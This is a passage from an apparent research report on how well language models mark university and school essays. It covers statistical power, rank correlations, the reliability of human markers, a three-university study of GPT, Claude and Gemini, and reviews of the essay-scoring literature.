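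A model whose marks correlate with the true scores at 0.5 would be a much better judge than a single Durham marker, whose marks correlate with them at about 0.23. The model's expected rho against the human averages would be half the perfect judge's, or 0.20 to 0.24. With 55 scripts, rho has to reach about 0.27 to be significant. The model would reach that in only 30% to 40% of such studies, and in the rest the researchers would report no significant rank agreement.

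A sixth human marker, with an expected rho of 0.11, would get a significant result in about one study in eight. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 650 scripts. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, gives a rule of thumb of 8 divided by the square of the correlation, which produces nearly the same number.

So the absence of a significant rho at Durham does not show that the models cannot rank essays. Yeadon and colleagues write that rank-order agreement "remains absent", which describes their estimates well, but the intervals allow for stronger agreement. The upper end of the interval for the blind committee was 0.34. Dividing that by 0.47 gives a correlation with the true scores of about 0.7. The data are equally compatible with a committee that judged the essays fairly well and one that could not tell which were better.

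The study had a good chance of recognising an excellent marker, since a perfect judge would have produced a significant result 85% to 96% of the time. Five models all failed to produce one, but this is weaker evidence than five independent failures would be, because the same noise in the human averages affected every comparison.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. If a marker's true rho is 0.11 and only values of at least 0.27 reach significance, every significant positive result will be about two and a half times the true value or more. A literature of small studies could therefore contain many disappointing results and a few impressive ones even if all the models were equally good.

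### Ties, narrow ranges and other traps

The formulas so far assume that the essays are independent, that they represent the work a university wants to mark, and that marks can take any value. Real trials usually break at least one of these assumptions.

Tied marks don't show which essays the marker thought were better. In the Italian study, the human markers gave at least half the essays the full six marks for pertinence, so a model had no human ranking to match within that half. Ties in the model's marks cause a similar problem. Suppose a model could rank every essay correctly but gives 62 to the weakest 80% and 65 to the rest. Its rho with the true order is only 0.69, because its marks don't separate the essays within each group.

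Range restriction is the statistical name for the way similar essays lower a correlation. If selection by human mark multiplies the spread of those marks by u, the correlation becomes:

new r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For example, a model whose marks correlate with human marks at 0.6 across a whole cohort would correlate at only about 0.35 on a group of middling essays with half the spread (u = 0.5).

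The formula also works in reverse, so choosing essays to spread the marks inflates the correlation. Kay and colleagues chose their 50 essays this way. This is a sensible way to see how a model treats very good and very bad work, but it makes ranking easier than it would be in an ordinary class. If the selection increases the spread by half, a correlation of 0.4 in the full cohort becomes about 0.55 in the sample.

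Studies that need students' consent may get an unrepresentative group of volunteers. Corsi and colleagues note that the mark distributions they gave the models came from volunteered work and may differ from those of the full cohorts. Relying on volunteers can change a model's apparent bias as well as its correlation with human marks. In Corsi and colleagues' results, the combined machine mark was on average 11.6 marks too high for work below 50 and 11.9 too low for Firsts. Replacing a tenth of a sample, all work below 50, with Firsts would therefore shift the average bias about 2.4 marks towards harshness, with no change in the model.

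Essays can also come in groups. At Durham, the 275 essays provided only 55 independent comparisons, one for each script, and Yeadon and colleagues rightly calculated their intervals from the 55. Using 275 would have narrowed the margin around a rho of zero from about 0.27 to 0.12 without adding information about the human order.

They were less cautious with the scientific plots, counting 1,400 plots from 100 submissions as 1,400 cases because students submitted each plot separately. A student who labels one plot carefully will probably label the next one carefully too. If errors within a submission correlated at 0.3 (an invented figure), 1,400 plots would carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. The correlations for plots would still be very high, but their margins of error would roughly double.

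The more correlations a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. Only one of the 21 rank correlations reported by Gaggioli and colleagues was significant, Claude's 0.27 for originality, with a p-value of 0.027. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the true correlation is zero. If all 21 true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold would be about 66%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0024. Claude's p-value is about eleven times that, so the result is not significant after the correction.

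Choosing the best of several prompts can also produce a result that is due to chance, even when nobody reports a p-value. Corsi and colleagues compared 27 prompts for each model, but only 27 Cambridge assignments had the complete marks needed for the comparison. They warn that the best prompt at a single university may rank first because of sampling noise. To guard against this, they chose one prompt for each model using assignments from all three universities together, then tested it on 608 other assignments. A lecturer who picks the best of a dozen prompts using 30 old essays, without testing it on others, lacks this protection.

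### More essays or more markers?

Human marking is usually the expensive part of a trial, so researchers have to decide whether to have more essays marked once or fewer essays marked several times. The formulas for noisy reference marks allow a direct comparison. When the expected rho is fairly small, the power of a study depends on the number of essays multiplied by the reliability of their reference marks. If single markers correlate at r and k of them mark each essay, this product is:

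essays × reliability = (total marks given) × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For a fixed total number of marks, the product is largest when k is 1, so in principle it is always better to spread the marks over more essays. How much better depends on r. The table shows how many essays a study needs for an 80% chance of a significant rho when the model's correlation with the true scores is 0.5. The total number of human marks is in brackets. All these figures are this report's own calculations.

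| Markers per essay | Single markers correlate at 0.054 | At 0.3 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 (580) | 103 (103) | 51 (51) |
| 2 | 305 (610) | 66 (132) | 40 (80) |
| 5 | 140 (700) | 44 (220) | 34 (170) |

When markers agree well, a second mark on the same essay adds little information. If agreement is 0.6 and a department has marked 60 essays once, marking 60 new essays would raise the power from 87% to 99%, while marking the old essays again would raise it to 94%. When markers barely agree, as at Durham, a second mark adds almost as much as marking a new essay. If the course has only 60 students, the only option is to add markers, but each of the 55 Durham scripts would need about 20 extra markers to bring the power close to 80%.

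Single marking loses its advantage if different people mark different essays and nobody adjusts for how harshly each person marks. If Durham's five markers had each marked a different set of 60 scripts, instead of all marking the same 60, the power to detect the same model would have risen from 44% to 52%, provided that the researchers first subtracted each marker's average. Without that adjustment, the power would have fallen to about 37%, because a script's rank would have depended partly on who marked it.

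Studies of human ratings in other fields disagree on whether it is better to rate more items or to rate each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations based on ratings of offensive and toxic text that 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many measures, and that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 per item could be better than fewer.

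The studies probably disagree because they asked different questions. Homan and colleagues wanted to detect which of two models was better, often by comparing each model's average distance from the mean human rating. Noise in that mean can hide a small difference between the models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) similarly found that detecting small differences between language systems could take ten or more ratings for each of 100 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters rises further when the simulation tracks each rater's habits, from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

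Raters' habits matter for essay marking too, especially when a university wants to measure bias. At Durham, markers' overall harshness had a standard deviation of about 4 marks. In a trial with a single marker, the average level of the reference marks would therefore be uncertain by nearly 8 marks either way, whether that person marked 50 essays or 5,000. Using five markers would reduce this uncertainty to about 3.4 marks.

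Some essays need two human markers so that the study can estimate how reliable the human marks are. If two people independently marked fifty essays and their marks had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.39 to 0.75. If the model's observed rho with the human marks were 0.39, its correlation with the true scores could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.62. Sampling error in rho would widen that range.

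The 300 marks given at Durham would be enough for five markers to mark 200 essays once and 50 twice, if that many essays were available. That makes 250 essays, about the number needed to estimate a rho of 0.5 to within 0.1. If the markers hardly agreed on the 50 double-marked essays, the researchers would know to add markers or choose a different assignment before drawing conclusions about the model.

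## Do the results hold from one university to another?

Corsi and colleagues tested this by having the same three models mark psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan with the same prompt designs. The models ranked the Cambridge work much as its human markers had, but agreed far less with the human ranking at the other two universities. At every university, all three models used a narrower spread of marks than the humans did, and they tended to be wrong in the same direction about the same assignments.

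### Three universities, 87 assignment questions

The 761 assignments came from 125 student volunteers, about six each, according to OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report by the same research project. All 133 Cambridge assignments were examination essays. The 456 from Manchester Metropolitan were coursework. Just over half of these were essays, and the rest were mainly research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. Nottingham's 172 were mostly coursework essays and responses to applied scenarios.

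The assignments answered 87 different questions, and at Cambridge each question had only about three answers. The correlations therefore measure how well a model ranks answers to many different questions, marked by many different people. A lecturer usually needs to rank answers to the same question, and this study can't show how well a model does that.

The models were GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, as they stood in March 2026. Corsi and colleagues could not use Google's larger models because of limits on how fast they could submit work. They set aside 153 assignments (20%) as a calibration set for choosing prompts and working out corrections. The results below come from the other 608.

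### Agreement at each university

The combined mark in the table is an average of the three models' marks that gives more weight to models with smaller errors on that university's calibration assignments. The 95% confidence intervals were calculated for this report with Bonett and Wright's formula.

| University and marker | Spearman's rho (95% interval) | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean absolute error | Same degree band |
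|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cambridge (106)** | | | | |
| Claude | 0.631 (0.49 to 0.74) | 0.493 | 6.3 | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 0.579 (0.42 to 0.70) | 0.484 | 5.1 | 62.3% |
| GPT | 0.671 (0.54 to 0.77) | 0.609 | 5.0 | 58.5% |
| Combined | 0.678 (0.54 to 0.78) | 0.607 | 5.2 | 63.2% |
| **Nottingham (138)** | | | | |
| Claude | 0.456 (0.30 to 0.58) | 0.409 | 5.9 | 47.8% |
| Gemini | 0.436 (0.28 to 0.57) | 0.378 | 5.1 | 56.5% |
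| GPT | 0.430 (0.28 to 0.56) | 0.345 | 5.7 | 47.8% |
| Combined | 0.481 (0.33 to 0.61) | 0.420 | 5.2 | 52.9% |
| **Manchester Metropolitan (364)** | | | | |
| Claude | 0.433 (0.34 to 0.52) | 0.334 | 8.3 | 36.8% |
| Gemini | 0.351 (0.25 to 0.44) | 0.318 | 8.6 | 34.3% |
| GPT | 0.336 (0.24 to 0.43) | 0.282 | 8.5 | 35.4% |
| Combined | 0.390 (0.30 to 0.48) | 0.344 | 8.3 | 34.9% |

Every interval excludes zero, so the models could partly reproduce the human order at all three universities. These results are much stronger than those from the short Durham essays or the Italian ones.

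The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the assignments as independent when the average student contributed about five to the test set. Even if this dependence doubled the sampling variance, the gap in rho between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan would remain statistically significant for the combined mark (p about 0.02), but the gap between Cambridge and Nottingham would not (p about 0.13).

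Corsi and colleagues conclude that no model was best everywhere, and that a university can only find out which one suits it by testing them on its own students' work. The evidence for this is weaker for ranking than for the size of errors. At Cambridge, GPT's rho was 0.04 higher than Claude's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Claude's lead of about 0.10 at Manchester Metropolitan is much harder to attribute to chance (p about 0.002, treating assignments as independent), and Claude also had the highest single-model rho at Nottingham. The data are therefore compatible with Claude ranking essays best at all three universities.

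Claude was also the harshest marker, with marks 3.4 to 4.2 too low on average, which gave it the largest errors at Cambridge and Nottingham. Adding 3.9 to all its marks reduced its average error on the whole test set from 7.4 to 6.7, about the same as the combined mark's error after a similar correction. A university that chose a model by uncorrected error could easily have rejected the one that ranked essays best.

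### Comparison with a constant 2:1

People OpRaise consulted thought agreement on the degree band was a more meaningful measure than correlation. But a marker could match many human bands by giving every assignment a 2:1 without reading any of them.

The table compares the combined mark with the marks of two imaginary markers, one who gives every assignment its university's average mark and one who gives every assignment a 2:1. The comparison is reasonably fair because the prompts gave the models the rough share of each university's work in each band. The table uses root mean squared error because, for the marker who always gives the average, it equals the standard deviation of the human marks.

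| University | Error, combined mark | Error, same average mark for all | Same band, combined mark | Same band, 2:1 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 7.3 | 9.0 | 63% | 53% |
| Nottingham | 6.7 | 7.0 | 53% | about 50% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 10.5 | 11.2 | 35% | 36% |

The 50% figure for Nottingham is approximate because it comes from the university's 34 calibration assignments. At Manchester Metropolitan, the three models matched the human band for 34% to 37% of assignments, no better than an imaginary marker who gives every assignment a 2:1. At Nottingham, Claude and GPT each had a root mean squared error of 7.6, worse than an imaginary marker who gives every assignment the average mark. The combined mark clearly beat both imaginary markers only at Cambridge.

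The models still did more than the constant marker at Manchester Metropolitan, where the combined mark had a rho of 0.39. Converting marks to bands loses much of that information. The average combined mark there was close to 60, the boundary between a 2:2 and a 2:1, so small errors could move an assignment into the wrong band.

### How much of the flattening is compression?

The combined mark was most accurate in the middle of the scale. On average, work that humans had marked from 60 to 64 received 1.7 marks too few, work in the 50s received 2.9 too many, and work from 65 to 69 received 3.9 too few. The errors were largest at the ends of the scale, where work below 50 received nearly 12 marks too many and Firsts received nearly 12 too few.

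Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. The published regression line implies that the Firsts had an average human mark of about 76. A second human with the same average and spread of marks, and a correlation of 0.6 with the first, would have given them about 71. By the same calculation, the second human would have marked work below 50 nearly 8 marks higher than the first. So ordinary disagreement between markers would produce about 5 marks of the 12-mark shortfall for Firsts and most of the excess for work below 50.

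Corsi and colleagues also report that the human mark alone explained 62% to 69% of the variation in the models' errors. The error is the machine mark minus the human mark, so it is bound to be related to the human mark. The figure would be 20% for the second human in this example and 100% for a marker that gave every essay the same mark.

The slope formula given earlier separates weak agreement from compression at each university. The slopes are estimates made for this report, because they use rho in place of the ordinary correlation and the ratios of spreads below come from the calibration set.

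| University | Rho, combined mark | Ratio of spreads | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Nottingham | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Cambridge and Nottingham have almost the same slope, but for different reasons. If the machine had spread its marks as widely as the humans did, two Cambridge assignments that the humans marked ten apart would have been nearly seven apart in the machine's marks. Compression reduced this gap to about three. At Nottingham, weak agreement alone would have reduced a ten-mark gap to about five, and compression had a smaller effect.

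A low ratio is not always a fault. A marker's squared errors are smallest when its spread equals the human spread times its correlation with the human marks, as in Page's regression. By that standard, the combined marks were too compressed only at Cambridge, where the ratio was 0.47 and the correlation 0.68. At the other two universities they were, if anything, too spread out. The researchers had also chosen each model's prompt by its root mean squared error, which favours marks close to the average when the ranking is poor.

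Students would still notice the effect. A marker that rarely goes far from 61 will award few Firsts, whatever the reason for its caution.

### Do the models make the same mistakes?

Universities often use two markers to reduce individual markers' errors. Combining several models in the same way made almost no difference here. Compared with the best single model at each university, the combined mark changed kappa by −0.002 at Cambridge, 0.010 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.011 at Nottingham, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

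Averaging works when one marker's error is unrelated to another's. If three markers have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has a correlation of c, then:

error of the average = error of one marker × √((1 + 2c) / 3)

If three markers' errors are independent (c = 0), their average mark has an error 42% smaller than a single marker's. The three models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so averaging their marks reduces the error by only about 3%. The published root mean squared errors match this, at 9.5 or 9.6 for the single models and 9.3 for the combined mark.

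The researchers also tried taking the middle mark of the three. In another method, they averaged the probabilities each model gave to every permitted mark and chose the mark with the highest result. Neither method did better than averaging the marks themselves. Corsi and colleagues suggest that averaging is mainly useful because it comes close to the best model's performance without anyone having to know which model that is.

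All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, with all of them below the human mark on 43.3% and all above it on 20.1%. Given how often each model marked too high or too low, independent errors would have shared a direction on only 18.8%. All three models gave the same degree band to 56% of assignments in OpRaise's analysis of the full set, while each matched the human band on only 42% to 44% of the test assignments.

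The 18.8% is a misleading benchmark, however, because every model's error is measured against the same human mark. If a human marker gave an essay ten marks too many, three models that marked it correctly would all appear to mark it too low. Corsi and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing the models' errors on assignments with the same human mark, and the correlations remain high, at 0.74 to 0.78. But essays with the same human mark can still differ in quality, and if the models correctly detected those differences, their errors would still correlate.

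How much of the models' agreement with each other reflects shared mistakes depends on how reliable the human marks are. The published figures imply that pairs of models correlated at about 0.81 with each other, and single models at about 0.45 with the human marks. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, shared recognition of quality would produce a correlation of only about 0.33 between models, and shared mistakes would have to account for the rest. If the reliability were only 0.25, the same figures could arise from three models that judged quality very well and made independent errors. Shared mistakes are the more likely explanation, because 0.25 would be very low for psychology marking and the models also rewarded features of the writing that had no detectable effect on human marks.

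The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human marks. A department should therefore not treat a second model's agreement as confirmation that the first model's mark is right.

### Stretching the marks

If machine marks are too close together, an exams office could spread them out by multiplying each mark's distance from the machine's average by a fixed number. It would then move all the marks up or down by the same amount so that their average matches the human one. With a machine average of 60 and a multiplier of 2, marks of 58, 60 and 64 become 56, 60 and 68 before that shift.

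Stretching the marks keeps the essays in the same order, so rho within a university cannot change. But it can increase the error. If an essay's mark is stretched from 64 to 68 and the essay was really worth 55, the error grows from 9 marks to 13. Corsi and colleagues used multipliers of 1.42 at Nottingham, 1.91 at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.11 at Cambridge, taken from the calibration set. For Claude, shifting the marks up raised kappa across all the universities from 0.393 to 0.459. Stretching them as well raised kappa to 0.491, but increased the average error from 6.7 marks to 7.6, which was higher than before any correction.

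There is a simple rule behind this. When machine marks have the same average and spread as human marks, with a correlation of r between them:

root mean squared error = standard deviation of human marks × √(2 × (1 − r))

If r is below 0.5, the error of the stretched marks is larger than the standard deviation, which is the error from giving every assignment the average mark. The combined mark's rho was below 0.5 at both Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. Stretching can restore a realistic number of Firsts at these universities, but many would go to the wrong students.

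### Why did Cambridge's results look better?

When the project published its first results in May 2026, the University of Cambridge's press release *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that the researchers suspected the range of grades was behind the differences between universities. It described the range as narrowest at Cambridge, but in the later paper Nottingham had the narrowest range, with a standard deviation of 6.8 marks in the full set compared with 8.6 at Cambridge.

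The explanation is plausible, because a machine that stays near the middle of the scale will have small errors wherever most of the human marks are near the middle. To test it, Corsi and colleagues used a Kitagawa decomposition. They divided the assignments into four groups by human mark: below 50, the 50s, the 60s, and 70 or above. A university's average error depends on how many assignments it has in each group and how large the errors are within each group. The decomposition shows how much of the gap in average error between two universities comes from each.

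The average error of the combined mark was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. The different mix of grades at the two universities accounted for only 0.4 marks of this gap, or 12%. The other 2.7 marks came from larger errors on work with similar human marks. For assignments with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. When assignments were grouped into narrower bands of five marks, the share due to the mix of grades rose to 15%.

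Nottingham's overall error matched Cambridge's only because two differences nearly cancelled out. Nottingham's mix of grades was easier for the models, which reduced the error by 0.72 marks, but errors within groups were larger, which added 0.78.

These figures measure the size of errors and are little evidence of how well the models rank assignments. Only 62, 65 and 68 are permitted in the 60s, so a marker that gave every assignment in that range 65 would never be off by more than three marks. The models' error of 2.4 at Cambridge may therefore be due more to giving marks close to 65 than to any skill at telling a low 2:1 from a high one. Some groups were also small, with only ten Cambridge assignments in the 50s and five below 50.

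The spread of human marks separately affects rho, and the range restriction formula can estimate by how much. If Nottingham's marks had been as varied as Cambridge's, its rho would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.48, which would close roughly half the gap between the two. Manchester Metropolitan's marks were the most varied of the three, which should have made ranking easier. With Cambridge's spread, its rho would have been about 0.32 instead of 0.39.

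The type of work may explain part of the remaining difference. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined mark was 6.0 marks too low for research reports but only 1.4 too low for coursework essays, which puts reports too far down the ranking. The effect is probably small, since removing it would raise the university's rho only to about 0.42 if reports and essays were equally good. Cambridge's essays were all written in exams and Manchester Metropolitan's work was all coursework, so the study cannot separate the effect of exam conditions from other differences between the two universities.

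### One official mark for each assignment

The study's main limit, described earlier, is that each assignment has only one official mark, so it can't measure how well human markers agree. Corsi and colleagues note that Cambridge's rho was within the range of published correlations between human markers, and that the other two universities' figures were near or below the bottom of that range. But those correlations come from other courses, decades earlier, and the correlation between human markers could differ at each of the three universities.

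Marking practices may differ between the universities in the study. The University of Cambridge's *PBS Part II Assessment & Classing Criteria* (2024) applies the Faculty of Biology's marking criteria to final-year psychology exam essays, and the university's guidance for that faculty describes blind double marking as common, especially in the final part of the degree. By contrast, the University of Nottingham's *Policy on marking and grading* recommends double marking where appropriate but requires only moderation. A moderator may check as few as 5% of submissions when between 101 and 400 students take an assessment, and is not allowed to change an individual student's mark in isolation. If these practices applied to the assignments in the study, many Cambridge marks would combine two people's judgements, while many Nottingham marks would be one person's.

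Double marking alone would not explain the gap between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. If single markers correlated at 0.5, averaging two of them would raise a rho of 0.39 to about 0.45, still far below Cambridge's 0.68. Manchester Metropolitan's marks would have to be only a third as reliable as Cambridge's for the models to have ranked the work equally well at both universities. If Cambridge's reliability were 0.8, the typical error in a human mark would be about 4 marks there and nearly 10 at Manchester Metropolitan. A difference that large seems unlikely, but only a second, independent set of human marks could rule it out.

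## What does the wider research on essay scoring report about ranking?

Most research on language models as essay markers uses school essays and English language tests. Some of these studies have thousands of essays, so chance affects their results much less than in a trial of sixty. But few of them report Spearman's rho, and reviewers have mostly collected kappa, which can be low even when a model ranks essays well. In two recent tests with more than a thousand essays each, general models' marks correlated with human marks at 0.58 or less.

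### What three reviews found

The broadest review, by Li and colleagues, covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. They recorded kappa for 38 studies, with values from 0.00 to 0.97, mostly above 0.30. They recorded correlations for another 22, ranging from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. They did not calculate an average because the studies differed too much in what they measured and how they reported it.

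In an earlier abstract of the synthesis, Li and colleagues described agreement as "generally moderate to good". They later dropped that description and now conclude that the evidence does not establish that agreement is high enough for scoring essays. Many of the kappas are below 0.70, the level testing researchers prefer for agreement between a machine and a human.

Emirtekin (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered Automated Assessment*, reports more favourable results. Of the 15 studies whose kappas Emirtekin classified, 11 had kappas above 0.60. Of the 12 studies that gave only a correlation, 11 had correlations of 0.70 or higher. Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, report results in between, with 14 of 24 kappas above 0.60.

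| Review | Studies | Work included | Systems included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 65, published and unpublished | Essays of any kind, in any language | General language models |
| Emirtekin | 49, all from peer-reviewed journals | 30 studies of essays, 19 of short or open-ended answers | General models and older ones such as BERT, often trained on marked work |
| Favero and colleagues | 46, published and unpublished | Argumentative essays in English, scored with a rubric | General models, some with further training |

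The reviews differ partly because they cover different work. Emirtekin's highest kappa, 0.99, comes from short answers, which are usually easier to mark than essays. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?*, a 2026 review of 42 studies, reports that models do well on short answers and closed questions, often about as well as human markers. Emirtekin also includes systems trained on human marks for similar work, and a lecturer with a chatbot and a rubric does not have such a system.

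They also differ in which result they take from each study. Li and colleagues' lowest kappa, 0.00, comes from a 2025 study by Kim of an English placement test, which Favero and colleagues put in their band for 0.41 to 0.60. Favero and colleagues also put a study by Lee and others in that band, although Li and colleagues report that its kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and essays. Favero and colleagues therefore seem to have classified at least some studies by their better results, so an ordinary prompt would probably achieve lower agreement than their counts suggest.

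### What a kappa hides about ranking

When a study gave several measures, Li and colleagues recorded kappa if there was one, then Pearson's correlation, and Spearman's rho only if the study gave neither. This rule is reasonable for a review of how closely marks agree, but it discards much of the evidence on ranking. Favero and colleagues list ten studies that report rho. Four of those also report kappa, so Li and colleagues' rule would leave out their rho values.

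The loss matters because kappa combines three things. When a step is a single mark, quadratic weighted kappa can be written as:

kappa = 2 × r × h × m / (h² + m² + b²)

Here r is Pearson's correlation, h and m are the standard deviations of the human and machine marks, and b is the bias. If one model's marks correlate with the human marks at 0.6 and have the same average and spread, its kappa is 0.60. Suppose a second model's marks correlate at 0.9, but have half the spread and are on average one human standard deviation too low. Its kappa is only 0.40, although it ranks the essays much better.

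Under this formula, a positive kappa can never be higher than Pearson's correlation, so a study with a kappa of 0.70 must have a correlation of at least 0.70. High kappas in the reviews are therefore good evidence of fairly similar rankings, at least on the essays tested. Low kappas could come from poor ranking, harsh marking or a narrow spread of marks, and readers can't tell which from the reviews.

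Pearson's correlation is a better but imperfect substitute for rho. Lundgren's prompt with graded papers had a Pearson correlation of 0.43 but a rho of 0.10, and under the rule the Pearson figure takes precedence. Li and colleagues also plot the two kinds of correlation together, so their range of 0.05 to 0.91 covers both, not just rank correlations.

Some high figures measure a model's consistency with itself rather than its agreement with human markers. *Utilizing large language models for EFL essay grading* (Yavuz, Çelik and Yavaş Çelik, 2024) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.972 across ten runs in which ChatGPT marked the same work with a detailed prompt. This appears to be the reliability of the average of the ten runs, in which case the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.78 for a single run.

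The study had 15 experienced instructors but only three essays, which the researchers had chosen as poor, average and good. A random ranking of three essays would be exactly right one time in six.

### Large tests on public essays

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent test of ranking, and it covers six models and 5,269 essays from two public collections. Most of the essays came from ASAP, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a set of American school essays released for a competition in 2012. Task 1 has 1,783 essays marked from 1 to 6, and Task 7 has 1,569 marked from 0 to 12. The other 1,917 essays came from DREsS, written by undergraduates learning English.

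The models received the question, the rubric and the essay, and returned a score with a short explanation. All the figures show agreement with the first human marker, or with the only marker for DREsS. Two people had scored every ASAP essay, so the table can compare each model's agreement with that of the second human.

| Marker | Kappa, ASAP Task 1 | Pearson, ASAP Task 1 | Pearson, ASAP Task 7 | Pearson, DREsS |
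|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | – |
| Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The models' kappas on Task 1 were very low, but their correlations with the human marks show that most of them followed the human order to a moderate degree. Llama 4 had half the kappa of Llama 3 but a correlation only 0.10 lower. Mathew and colleagues do not report rho, and because Task 1 has only six possible marks, there must be many ties.

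Noisy human marks can't explain the models' results here as they could at Durham. If two markers correlate at 0.72, each would be expected to correlate at 0.85 with the true scores, meaning the marks a perfect judge would give. After correction for noise in the human marks, Llama 3's correlation with the true scores on Task 1 is about 0.65, and GPT-5 mini's is about 0.39. By these estimates, calculated for this report, every model is well behind an ordinary ASAP marker.

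Newer models were not consistently better, and GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 on all three sets. But GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the test did not include the larger models that Corsi and colleagues used in March 2026.

*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a conference paper, reports a similar level of agreement for ChatGPT-4o. On 1,244 essays by non-native speakers from the Cambridge Learning Corpus, the model's overall scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 with human scores (95% confidence interval about 0.54 to 0.62). The abstract gives no rank correlation, but if both sets of scores followed bell curves, a Pearson correlation of 0.58 would correspond to a rho of about 0.56.

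The gaps between human and machine scores were largest at the ends of the scale. The researchers used a Bland-Altman analysis, which is based on the average of both marks, as is Wetzler and colleagues' grouping. Mathew and colleagues found a similar pattern but grouped essays by human score alone, so their result is weaker evidence of compression. Thirteen of the studies that Favero and colleagues reviewed also describe models as cautious in using the scale.

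The largest of these tests is by Kucia and colleagues, whose results on bias were described earlier. Their best kappas were 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, 0.41 on DREsS and 0.32 on ELLIPSE. They give no correlations, but a kappa of 0.60 means that Pearson's correlation on ASAP 2.0 was at least 0.60. Harsh marking could explain much of the lower kappa on ELLIPSE, where the best model's scores were 0.66 of a point too low on average. The models also scored six traits on ELLIPSE but gave only one overall mark on ASAP 2.0, so the two kappas are not directly comparable.

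### Do public essay sets give higher figures?

Li and colleagues observed that studies using standard sets such as ASAP and TOEFL11 tended to report higher agreement than studies of smaller classroom tasks. TOEFL11 contains 12,100 essays written for an English test by university applicants with eleven different first languages. Li and colleagues say their observation is only descriptive, and the studies listed by Favero and colleagues do not clearly show the same pattern. Among the listed studies that reported kappa, it was above 0.60 in 11 of the 19 that used only established sets and 3 of the 5 that introduced their own essays, by this report's count. Most of the small studies with new essays did not report kappa.

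There are still good reasons to expect higher figures from many public essay sets, and the most important is probably their wider range of ability. People who take a language test range from those who can barely write a paragraph to those who write fluently, while university students have already passed several selections and write essays of more similar quality.

Short tasks may also help. Essays average 363 words in ASAP 2.0 and 192 in ASAP Task 7, and the questions need little specialist knowledge, so a model can judge an essay from its text and the question alone. But the results for Durham's short essays show that short length doesn't guarantee agreement.

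Trained markers give more reliable scores, but this raises a model's correlation with those scores only modestly. A model whose marks correlate with the true scores at 0.65 would be expected to correlate at 0.55 with a marker as reliable as ASAP's, and at 0.50 with university markers who correlate with each other at 0.6.

Another possibility is that the models saw the essays and their marks in training. ASAP has been public since 2012, and Favero and colleagues warn that its age and visibility raise this risk. They found no study that had tested for it. Any effect on ordinary prompting may be small, since Mathew and colleagues found that Llama 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini did about as well on the newer DREsS essays as on ASAP. This is weak evidence, because DREsS is also public and uses a different scale. TOEFL11 requires a paid licence, so it is less likely to be in training data, but it could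 still be there.

Researchers can also use large public sets to train a scorer on some of the essays and test it on others. Eleven studies in Favero and colleagues' lists used ASAP and reported kappa, and six reported values above 0.60. Four of those six trained the model further, and the other two included marked examples in the prompt. None of the five lower-scoring studies trained the model further. These counts were made for this report, and some of the studies also used other essays, but they suggest that the highest ASAP figures are a poor guide to how well a general model would score essays when given only instructions.

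### How far do the results apply to university essays?

Undergraduates are well represented in this research, but usually as language learners. Of the 50 studies in Li and colleagues' count that stated the writers' level, 24 used undergraduates and only three used elementary pupils. Jordán, Yin and colleagues say that most scoring systems have been tested mainly on writing below secondary-school level, but this count does not support that for recent language models. The more serious gap is in essays meant to show knowledge of a subject, which only seven of the 65 studies used, while 55 used language-learning tasks.

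Agreement can be high even when essays cover subject content. The highest correlation in the synthesis, 0.91, comes from a study in which GPT-4 marked secondary pupils' answers to physics essay questions. Such questions may have fairly definite right answers, like the structured physics questions at Durham.

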